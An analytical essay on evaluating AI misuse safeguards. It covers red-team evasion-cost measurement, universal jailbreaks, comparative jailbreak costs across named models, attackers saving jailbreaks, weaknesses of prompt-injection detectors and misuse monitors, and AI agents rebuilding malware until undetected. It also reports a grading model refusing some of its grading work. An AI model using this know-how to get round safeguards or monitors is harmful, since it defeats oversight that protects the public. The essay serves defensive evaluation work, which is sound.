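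A red team can measure how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard, but not how many attackers would make that effort. If getting through takes 50 hours, that may stop almost everyone who is just curious but almost nobody who has spent a year planning an attack. To estimate harm, an evaluator needs to know both how much effort evasion takes and how much attackers are willing to make.

### From evasion cost to risk

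*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine the two. The hypothetical developer has a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm without safeguards. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks.

The developer first measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps toward causing harm, and red teamers try to get the model to answer them, in any order. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The scores give a curve for each red teamer that shows how many requests the model had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

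The test has to modify two safeguards, account bans and the daily patching of known jailbreaks. Real bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer only tells members when the system would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes two days and a red teamer would have lost five accounts, the developer adds ten days. Daily patching would come too late in the test, because a red teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon. A real attacker might be able to use only three answers a day and find the jailbreak patched the next morning. The test system therefore patches jailbreaks after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

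Experts then estimate how many attempts people make each year, how long attackers persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. For each situation (no assistant, an unprotected assistant, or a protected one), the yearly risk is

risk = a × D × Σ f(t) × p(t)

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, f(t) is the share of attempts on which the attacker spends time t, and p(t) is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. (The paper uses an integral because time is continuous.) The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

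The red team's results affect p(t) for the protected assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the rate at which an attacker makes requests to the unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. An attacker with the protected assistant makes the same progress as one with the unprotected assistant, but takes E(r) longer.

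Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and finding a jailbreak takes two months, but every request works after that. A three-month attempt then gets one month of useful help, and a twelve-month attempt gets ten months.

| Effort per attempt | Attempts a year | Success, no assistant | Success, unprotected assistant | Success, protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
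| 3 months | 3 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 12 months | 1 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

If each success counts as one unit of damage, the uplift is 0.46 − 0.13 = 0.33 successes a year. Without safeguards it would be 0.79. The safeguards stop all six short attempts, but most of the remaining risk comes from the one attacker who persists for a year. If two of the ten attempts lasted a year and only five lasted a month, the same red-team results would give an uplift of 0.63, nearly twice as high.

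The baseline has to be the risk with no assistant. The paper defines a separate success probability for that case, but its printed equation for the baseline uses the unprotected assistant's probability instead, apparently by mistake. That equation gives 0.46 − 0.92 = −0.46, which would mean that releasing the assistant reduces risk. When evasion takes very long, the fourth equation can give an attacker a lower probability of success than they would have without the assistant. Such an attacker would stop using it, so the evaluator should take the higher of the two probabilities.

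The baseline also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. One of its examples is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Similarly, the uplift that a provider's model gives attackers can shrink because a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though total risk has grown.

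### When a universal jailbreak appears

A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. Millions of users may look for one after a model's release, so a pre-release test soon goes out of date. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working throughout the deployment, with access to the same forums and black markets as attackers. If the estimated risk is heading above the developer's limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

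To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless overnight. Risk rose gradually, because attackers still needed time for the rest of their work, and crossed the limit after three months. (Their printed pseudo-code appears to count progress from before the jailbreak twice, which would overstate the risk afterwards.)

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. This is doubtful, since news of a working jailbreak could well attract people who would otherwise not have tried. The table shows how the uplift in the ten-attempt example changes if a universal jailbreak removes the two months of evasion work. It assumes that two months of useful help give a 6% chance of success, and that any additional attackers have the same mix of persistence as the original ones and would not have tried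 without the assistant.

| Months after the jailbreak | Attempts unchanged | New attempts double | New attempts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.11 | 1.53 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 1.71 | 2.63 |

If the developer's limit is 0.65, the uplift crosses it after about 2.7 months if the number of attempts stays the same, 1.7 months if it doubles and one month if it triples. Responding within one month is fast enough in the first case but leaves no margin in the last.

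Assuming a fixed number of attempts can also make safeguards look worse than they are. If bans and refusals deterred half of all attackers from starting, the risk with the protected assistant would fall from 0.46 to 0.23 and the uplift from 0.33 to 0.10, provided those attackers didn't move to another service.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say this kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, because the developer probably couldn't respond in time.

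### How much current safeguards cost to break

The widely quoted 40-fold increase in the time needed to evade safeguards comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. In the first test, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on requests about biological misuse. In the second, experts needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak.

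The increase comes from comparing only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse, and depends partly on whether a public jailbreak happened to be available, so it doesn't describe safeguards in general. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and basic ones still worked on some recent systems. The effect on risk is also uncertain. Seven hours would deter someone who is just curious, but it is a small part of an attempt that lasts months. The Institute points out that a novice would need far longer than an expert, but that would be true only until someone shared the jailbreak.

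Newer figures are in dollars instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The novice in the safety case has up to $30,000 and so could spend $14,000, though few novices would have the necessary tools. An attacker could also switch to a model that is cheaper to jailbreak, such as Grok 4.5.

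Experts had more success against GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card states that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones the Institute reported, and the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The fixes may be one reason FAR.AI found nothing, but FAR.AI also says its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. An evasion cost is therefore meaningful only together with the attacker's skill, tools and budget.

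This also makes it hard to compare over time how many expert hours an attack takes. In February 2026, the Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, attacks will take fewer expert hours even against safeguards that haven't changed. To separate the effect of better attack tools from that of changes in the safeguards, an evaluator can test old and new safeguards with the same tools, then test the current safeguards with the best tools available.

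### Attackers who save their best jailbreaks

Field data and red-team tests may both miss a jailbreak that an attacker has but hasn't used yet. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that strategic attackers have a reason to wait, because using a jailbreak makes it easier for the provider to discover and patch, and the next model will be more useful to attack.

The essay describes this choice with a simple model. A jailbreak's half-life, h, is the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. The capability doubling time, τ, is how long AI capabilities take to double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds a fixed amount to the jailbreak's value, so one worth $100 today is worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Relative to using the jailbreak now, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

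U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is how much more valuable it has become. The product is largest at

Δ = h / ln 2 − τ

or at zero if this is negative. The essay takes 4.3 months for τ, from the research group METR's measure of how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing. Waiting then pays if the half-life is longer than about 3 months. With a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is 13 months. The jailbreak has only a 47% chance of surviving that long, but it would be worth about four times as much, so its expected value rises from $100 to $190. A provider that offered a bounty of $150 would be paying more than the jailbreak could earn today, but a patient attacker would still refuse.

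The conclusion depends heavily on the half-life, which nobody has measured for unused jailbreaks. The public jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues followed on forums usually lasted a few days to a week. With half-lives that short, attackers should use them immediately. But those jailbreaks were short-lived partly because people were using them. The essay compares secret jailbreaks to unpublished software exploits, which have a median survival time of about five years. With that as the half-life, the best delay is almost seven years. Few attackers would wait that long, so the model probably leaves out some disadvantages of waiting.

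One risk of delay is that the attacker may be arrested, run out of money or lose interest. Suppose the jailbreak's half-life is 12 months and the attacker has a 50% chance of dropping out within 6 months. The combined half-life is then 4 months, because 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. This reduces the best delay from 13 months to about 1.5.

The other inputs are uncertain too. Based on tests up to 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles about every eight months. With τ = 8 and a half-life of 12 months, the attacker's best delay is about 9 months. If the jailbreak's value doubled with each capability doubling instead of rising by a fixed amount, attackers would wait forever if the half-life was longer than the doubling time and would not wait at all otherwise. In the model, attackers also choose only once between using the jailbreak now and using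 it later, but a real attacker could use it sparingly now and keep it for the next AI model.

*Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's analysis of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that a jailbreak for a downloaded copy of an open-weight model never expires. But the copy never becomes more capable either, so an attacker has no reason to save the jailbreak for later unless it might also work on newer models.

The essay says some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be stockpiling jailbreaks, but it offers no direct evidence. A provider could look for evidence by replaying jailbreaks that first appear after a new model's release against older versions of its safeguards. If many would have worked months earlier, attackers may have been saving them, or may have found them only after the new model gave them a reason to look.

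### Why a better score may not mean a safer system

Most tests score a single safeguard, for example by its block rate, and don't measure how much effort it takes to evade safeguards. For example, OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 12 tries with GPT-6 Astra, up from about 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but whether it is enough to stop an attacker depends on the system's other safeguards, especially how quickly it bans accounts.

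A safeguard's score can also improve without any change in how many attacks succeed. Suppose a filter catches 90 of 100 attacks, and the model itself refuses 60 of those 90. If better training makes the model refuse all 90, the same 10 attacks still succeed. The evaluator should therefore test the safeguards together. If a new model is more capable, harm can increase even when fewer attacks succeed. A drop from 41 to 8.5 successes per 100 requests is almost fivefold, but if each success does ten times as much harm, total harm roughly doubles.

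A safeguard can score well against a fixed set of attacks but do little to stop attackers who adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested a detector that checks web pages for hidden instructions before an AI agent reads them. The detector blocked 94.53% of the original attack pages. But when attackers could make up to 64 attempts at each task, it reduced their success rate only from 93.55% to 84.18%. It also lowered the agent's success rate on tasks without an attack from 97.85% to 91.21%.

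A score of zero successful attacks can be fragile too. *The Same Zero* (2026) discusses a defence that decides what an AI agent may do by checking records of where the information in its memory came from. No attacks succeeded while the records were intact, but 8.8% succeeded when 10% of the confirmations in them were forged. A defence that doesn't rely on such records could also score zero, and its score wouldn't change if they were forged.

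Errors in grading can also make safeguards look better than they are. In the tests for *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the AI model that graded the answers refused to grade 240 of 8,003. A second grader judged 167 of the 240 to be successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. The study also found that safeguards can block prompts without preventing harm. With no defence, 74% of attacks succeeded. A dedicated guard model reduced the success rate to 3%, but five of the other six safeguards left it within the margin of error of the 74% figure.

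When a monitor raises the alarm also matters. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors that watch an AI agent's work for signs of misuse. The best monitors were good at distinguishing harmless tasks from harmful ones that a user had split into innocent-looking steps. But all the monitors were poor at raising the alarm after the agent's first harmful action and before the attack was complete. Most scoring methods count an alarm as a success even if it comes after the agent has sent stolen data to an attacker, which is too late to prevent the theft.

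### Combining tests with field data

Field data can supply some information that a red team can't, such as how long attackers persist. A provider can measure the time between an operator's first and last harmful requests across all linked accounts. Bans cut many of these records short, so the evaluator should treat a banned operator's measured time as a minimum. Most of these operators will have been attempting less serious misuse, and people planning a severe attack may persist longer.

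Field data can also show how realistic the tests are. Suppose a provider finds 40 different jailbreaks in live traffic over six months, and its red team had already found only 12 of them. Attackers are using many methods the red team missed, so the tests probably overestimate how hard the safeguards are to evade. The 40 should include any found through random audits, because the provider's detectors may miss the same methods as its red team.

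Jailbreaks from the field can then become part of the next test. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with both new rounds of automated attacks and regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. Providers should report the two results separately. If a model blocks all of 900 old jailbreaks and half of 100 new ones, the combined score is 95%, but 50% is a better guide to how it will do against attackers who adapt.

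Finally, the record of severe events can be used to test the risk model. In the ten-attempt example, the model predicts 0.46 successes a year with the safeguards, which gives a 40% chance of 24 months without one. If a more pessimistic expert predicts two a year, the chance is only 2%. If both predictions seemed equally likely at first, 24 months without a success make the model's prediction about 96% likely. The same record is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work. If they did nothing, there would be 0.92 successes a year and still a 16% chance of none in 24 months, so the record raises the odds that they work as the model predicts only from even to about 5 to 2. If the provider would notice only half of all successes, a record with none noticed raises those odds to about 8 to 5.

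## Decide how long an estimate stays valid, and report it

Whatever the method, an estimate describes the safeguard during the study. Attackers, models and detectors keep changing afterwards, so the evaluator has to decide how often to measure again and when people should stop relying on the old figure.

### How much data to average

Suppose random audits have long found about 20 cases of misuse a week, and misuse then rises by 30%. Auditors would expect to find 26 cases the next week. Chance alone typically shifts a weekly count of 20 by about 4.5, so 26 would not be unusual. Over four weeks they would expect 104 cases rather than 80, a difference of 2.7 times the typical variation, which is hard to dismiss as chance. If the old rate comes from only four earlier weeks, the baseline is uncertain too, and the difference is only 1.8 times the typical variation. By the end of those four weeks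 of new audits, attackers may also have changed their methods again.

Averaging over more weeks reduces noise but makes the estimate lag behind the current level. This table shows the errors when misuse rises by one case a week and the evaluator estimates the current level by averaging recent weeks. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared noise and lag errors.

| Weeks averaged | Typical error from chance | Error from lag | Combined error |
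|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows the same pattern in a simulated economy. Estimates from 40 observations were erratic, those from 160 were smooth but very late, and those from 80 were the best of the three.

The best window is shorter when things change faster. According to *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024), its length is roughly proportional to Δ^(−2/3), where Δ is the largest change from one period to the next. If attackers adapt eight times as fast, the window should be a quarter as long, and even then the error doubles. Since nobody knows Δ in advance, the paper's method compares each window with all the shorter ones. If a long window's average differs from a shorter one's by more than chance would explain, the long window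 probably includes data that are too old.

Both sides of the comparison also have to be recent. Otherwise, an increase in attackers can make a filter look less effective than it is, as in the earlier example where a new model raised demand.

### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

A statistical test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the evaluator runs it once. Repeating the test as data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 14% after five looks, 19% after ten and 32% after 50 (about a year of weekly checks), according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, gives 19% for five looks, apparently by mistake.) Testing each week's data separately raises the chance further, to 93% over 52 weeks, because the tests share no data.

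Medical researchers usually plan a few looks at the data in advance and use a stricter significance threshold at each one, such as 1.6% for five looks. This works well for a trial with an end date, but a provider needs to monitor a safeguard for as long as it runs and can't schedule its checks around jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size, chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. The evaluator can therefore look as often as they like and stop whenever they like. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, give a version for large samples:

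estimate ± s × √[ 2(tρ² + 1) / (t²ρ²) × ln( √(tρ² + 1) / α ) ]

Here t is the number of observations, s is their standard deviation and α is the permitted error rate. The evaluator chooses ρ beforehand to make the interval as narrow as possible at a particular sample size. With α = 5%, the interval at that size is about 55% wider than an ordinary one, so matching the ordinary interval's precision takes about 2.4 times as much data.

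Waudby-Smith and colleagues also applied the method to 5,231 hospital patients with sepsis, to test whether limiting intravenous fluids affected deaths within 30 days. In their most careful analysis, the interval included zero from the 1,000th patient to the last, though it had nearly excluded zero by the end. The researchers could have kept adding patients without inflating the error rate. An analysis that ignored differences between patients would have concluded after fewer than 1,500 patients that the limit saved lives. Confidence sequences allow repeated looks at the data, but they don't correct for differences between the groups being compared. The method also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.

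The method still works when effects change over time, but the interval covers the average effect since the start. In the four-month filter example, this average is 59% at the end of month four, when the current effect is 40%. If the filter then stopped working completely, the average over the first year would still be about 20%, and with enough data the interval would exclude zero even after eight months with no effect.

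Starting a new sequence each month solves this problem, though each new interval starts out wide. The evaluator can allow each of the 12 sequences an error rate of about 0.4% to keep the chance of any error in a year to 5%. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) suggests ending an experiment when the interval excludes zero, or when it is so narrow around zero that any remaining effect is too small to matter. The second rule would help a provider decide when to retire a filter.

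Providers also have few reliable labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many machine-made labels with a small number of true ones, and raises an alarm when a model's average error since deployment rises too far above a benchmark. This method would suit an audit in which a language model labels most conversations and people check some of them. But because it averages all errors since deployment, months of good results can delay the alarm. *CENTRY* (2026) points out that existing monitoring methods don't adjust the system in response to what they detect, so staff still have to decide what to do.

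*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody had applied such methods to judging evidence for AI governance. A provider that uses them this way should first test them on old data in which it already knows when the effect changed.

### Change-point detection

Change-point detection tests only whether the effect has changed. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, build a detector from confidence sequences. The detector starts a new sequence with every observation and declares a change when no single value lies inside all the intervals. For example, the sequence that began at launch might put a filter's reduction between 55% and 70%, while one that began ten weeks later puts it between 30% and 50%. The detector would declare a change because these intervals don't overlap.

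If nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations. With weekly data and α = 1%, that is at least 100 weeks. A change half as large takes roughly four times as long to detect.

The method assumes that the effect changes on a single date. That is reasonable when somebody posts a jailbreak on a forum and everyone starts to use it, but not when attackers learn a little each month. In the filter example, the effect began to fade immediately, so the detector had no stable level to compare with. It would probably raise an alarm eventually, but the guarantee about delay wouldn't apply.

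Shekhar and Ramdas also offer a version in which the evaluator states in advance which values are normal. A provider could use its own published claim, such as a reduction of at least 50%. The alarm then also sounds when the data contradict that claim. Because new sequences keep starting, good results from the early months can't hide a recent decline. This version is probably the most useful for a safeguard whose effect fades.

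### Events that should trigger a new estimate

The provider often knows about a change before it affects the counts. It should make a new estimate after any of these events:

| Event | What it makes out of date | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|
| The provider releases a new model | The counterfactual, because the model attracts attackers and lets them do more | Misuse with and without the safeguard, from the first day |
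| Somebody publishes a jailbreak | Misuse with the safeguard | The share of current attempts that succeed |
| The detector's sensitivity drops | All counts since the last check of its accuracy | Sensitivity on newly labelled traffic |
| The provider changes its enforcement rules | Ban counts, and perhaps the definition of misuse | One sample of traffic under both sets of rules |
| A rival service tightens or loosens its safeguards | The displacement range | Operators arriving from that service or leaving for it |

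The last of these events can change the net effect even if nothing changes on the provider's own service. If a rival's new filter reduces the share of prevented episodes that move elsewhere from 30% to 10%, the net effect in month four goes from −280 to −360.

A provider should also make estimates on a fixed schedule, for example monthly, and not only after surges, which tend to end by themselves.

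### When attackers adapt automatically

Some attackers can now adapt faster than an evaluator can collect four weeks of data. In September 2026, Anthropic described an espionage group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that had targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. When a product detected it, the agents kept rebuilding the malware until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to refine the process.

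The case concerns antivirus and similar products, so it doesn't show that the group could get past Claude's own safeguards as quickly. Anthropic doesn't report how long each rebuild took. It says that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them. An attacker could probably automate attempts to evade a filter in a similar way, since they can tell from its refusals which attempts failed. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2026 that attackers were increasingly using autonomous systems made up of several AI agents.

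If attackers adapted every three days, a four-week estimate would average over about nine rounds of adaptation, so it would describe the policy of updating the filter rather than any one version. To evaluate a single version, the provider would have to rely on repeated red-team tests, which can produce results within hours.

### A reporting form

"Our filter cuts misuse by 40%" leaves out almost everything a reader needs to judge the claim. This form is filled in for the filter example, with a holdout of 5% of operators:

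| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter reduced successful fraud episodes on this service by at least 20% |
| Effect | Period effect, compared with never having had the filter: a 40% reduction (95% interval 20% to 55%), or about 400 episodes if it covered everyone |
| Dates | 1–30 September 2026, the filter's fourth month |
| Units | Successful episodes a month; linked accounts count as one operator |
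| Comparison | 5% of operators, chosen at random at launch and left without the filter |
| Safeguard version | Filter 3.0, unchanged since launch |
| Detector version | Detector 2.1 for all four months; accuracy measured again in September, separately for each group |
| Displacement range | Between 20% and 60% of prevented episodes moved to other services, for a net reduction of 160 to 320 |
| Assumptions | Episodes are independent; blocked operators don't move to accounts in the comparison group; each prevented episode leads to at most one elsewhere; no other service benefits |
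| Analyses so far | Four, one a month, all planned before launch and all published |
| Expiry date | 15 October 2026, or the first trigger event if earlier |
| What would overturn the claim | A new audit of September's traffic that puts the whole interval below 20%, or evidence that at least 13 of the comparison group's 50 episodes came from operators whom the filter had blocked on other accounts |

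The displacement range leaves out sampling error. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives a net reduction of between 80 episodes (40% of 200) and 440 episodes (80% of 550). A reader who needs a net reduction of at least 100 can't be sure of it from this report, even though the claim about the service itself is well supported.

The expiry date depends on how fast the effect has recently faded. The reduction fell by 10 percentage points between the third and fourth months. If a decision can tolerate an error of 10 points and the effect keeps fading at that rate, the estimate stays valid for about a month. That month starts in mid-September, because a monthly average best describes the middle of the month. A later expiry date would require an assumption about the shape of the decline. If the analysis takes until 5 October, readers have ten days to use the result.

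The number 13 is also calculated. Without those 13 episodes, the comparison group would have had 37, which corresponds to 740 for the whole service. The corresponding figure with the filter is 600, only 19% lower. A small holdout is very sensitive to this kind of movement, so the provider should look for it even if it affects only a few operators.

A lower figure for October would show that the September figure no longer describes how well the filter is working. It wouldn't overturn the claim, which is about September.

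### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor can't check this form from the form alone. They would need:

- the analysis plan, with proof of when the provider wrote it
- the random assignment of operators and the evidence that links their accounts
- a random sample of stored traffic, including conversations that no detector flagged
- dated records of changes to the filter, the detector, the models and the rules
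- all earlier estimates, including unpublished ones
- the evidence for the displacement range, including any counts from other companies

They would also need enough time to label conversations themselves. If an auditor rereads 500 conversations that the provider labelled harmless and finds no misuse, up to 0.6% of the conversations with that label could still be misuse. That is more than the 0.38% prevalence in the earlier detector example, so a check of this size could miss as much misuse as the provider reported.

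No American law requires an audit of this kind. The closest is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which from 2028 requires developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. California and New York don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

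The Illinois audit covers whether a developer follows its own published framework for catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most fraud and fake sexual images fall outside that definition. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, but a developer could pass by taking every step it promised, even if its filter no longer had any effect. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An outdated figure for a filter against biological misuse might violate that rule, particularly if the developer knew the effect had faded.

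The law's schedule is also slow. A developer must review its framework once a year and publish new risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer must also state in the framework what would trigger an update, but the law doesn't require those triggers to include published jailbreaks or changes at rival services.

The White House commitments are due much sooner but are less demanding. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that these pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's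 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls on whether models "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". These controls concern how models behave, so a company could meet the deadlines without measuring misuse by its users.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Publishing the whole form could help attackers. They would learn where to concentrate from the detector's accuracy on each kind of misuse, and details of the holdout could help them find the accounts without a filter. They would learn even from a low overall figure that evasion is worth trying. But most of the form, including the dates, units, comparison, assumptions and expiry date, is of little use to them. Secrecy also protects less than it may seem to, because attackers can learn a lot by testing the filter themselves.

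A provider can also use secrecy to hide a bad result. The Illinois law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The state receives the audit report with redactions, so the auditor may be the only outsider who knows whether a redaction hides a security detail or a failed safeguard.

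A provider could publish the effect, its uncertainty and its expiry date immediately, and give the auditor the detector's accuracy and the details of the holdout. It could make those details public once it has replaced the detector and drawn a new holdout. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report on the first day, to prove later that it hadn't altered the report. This would delay public scrutiny by a few months, but an attacker would learn only about a detector that the provider no longer uses.
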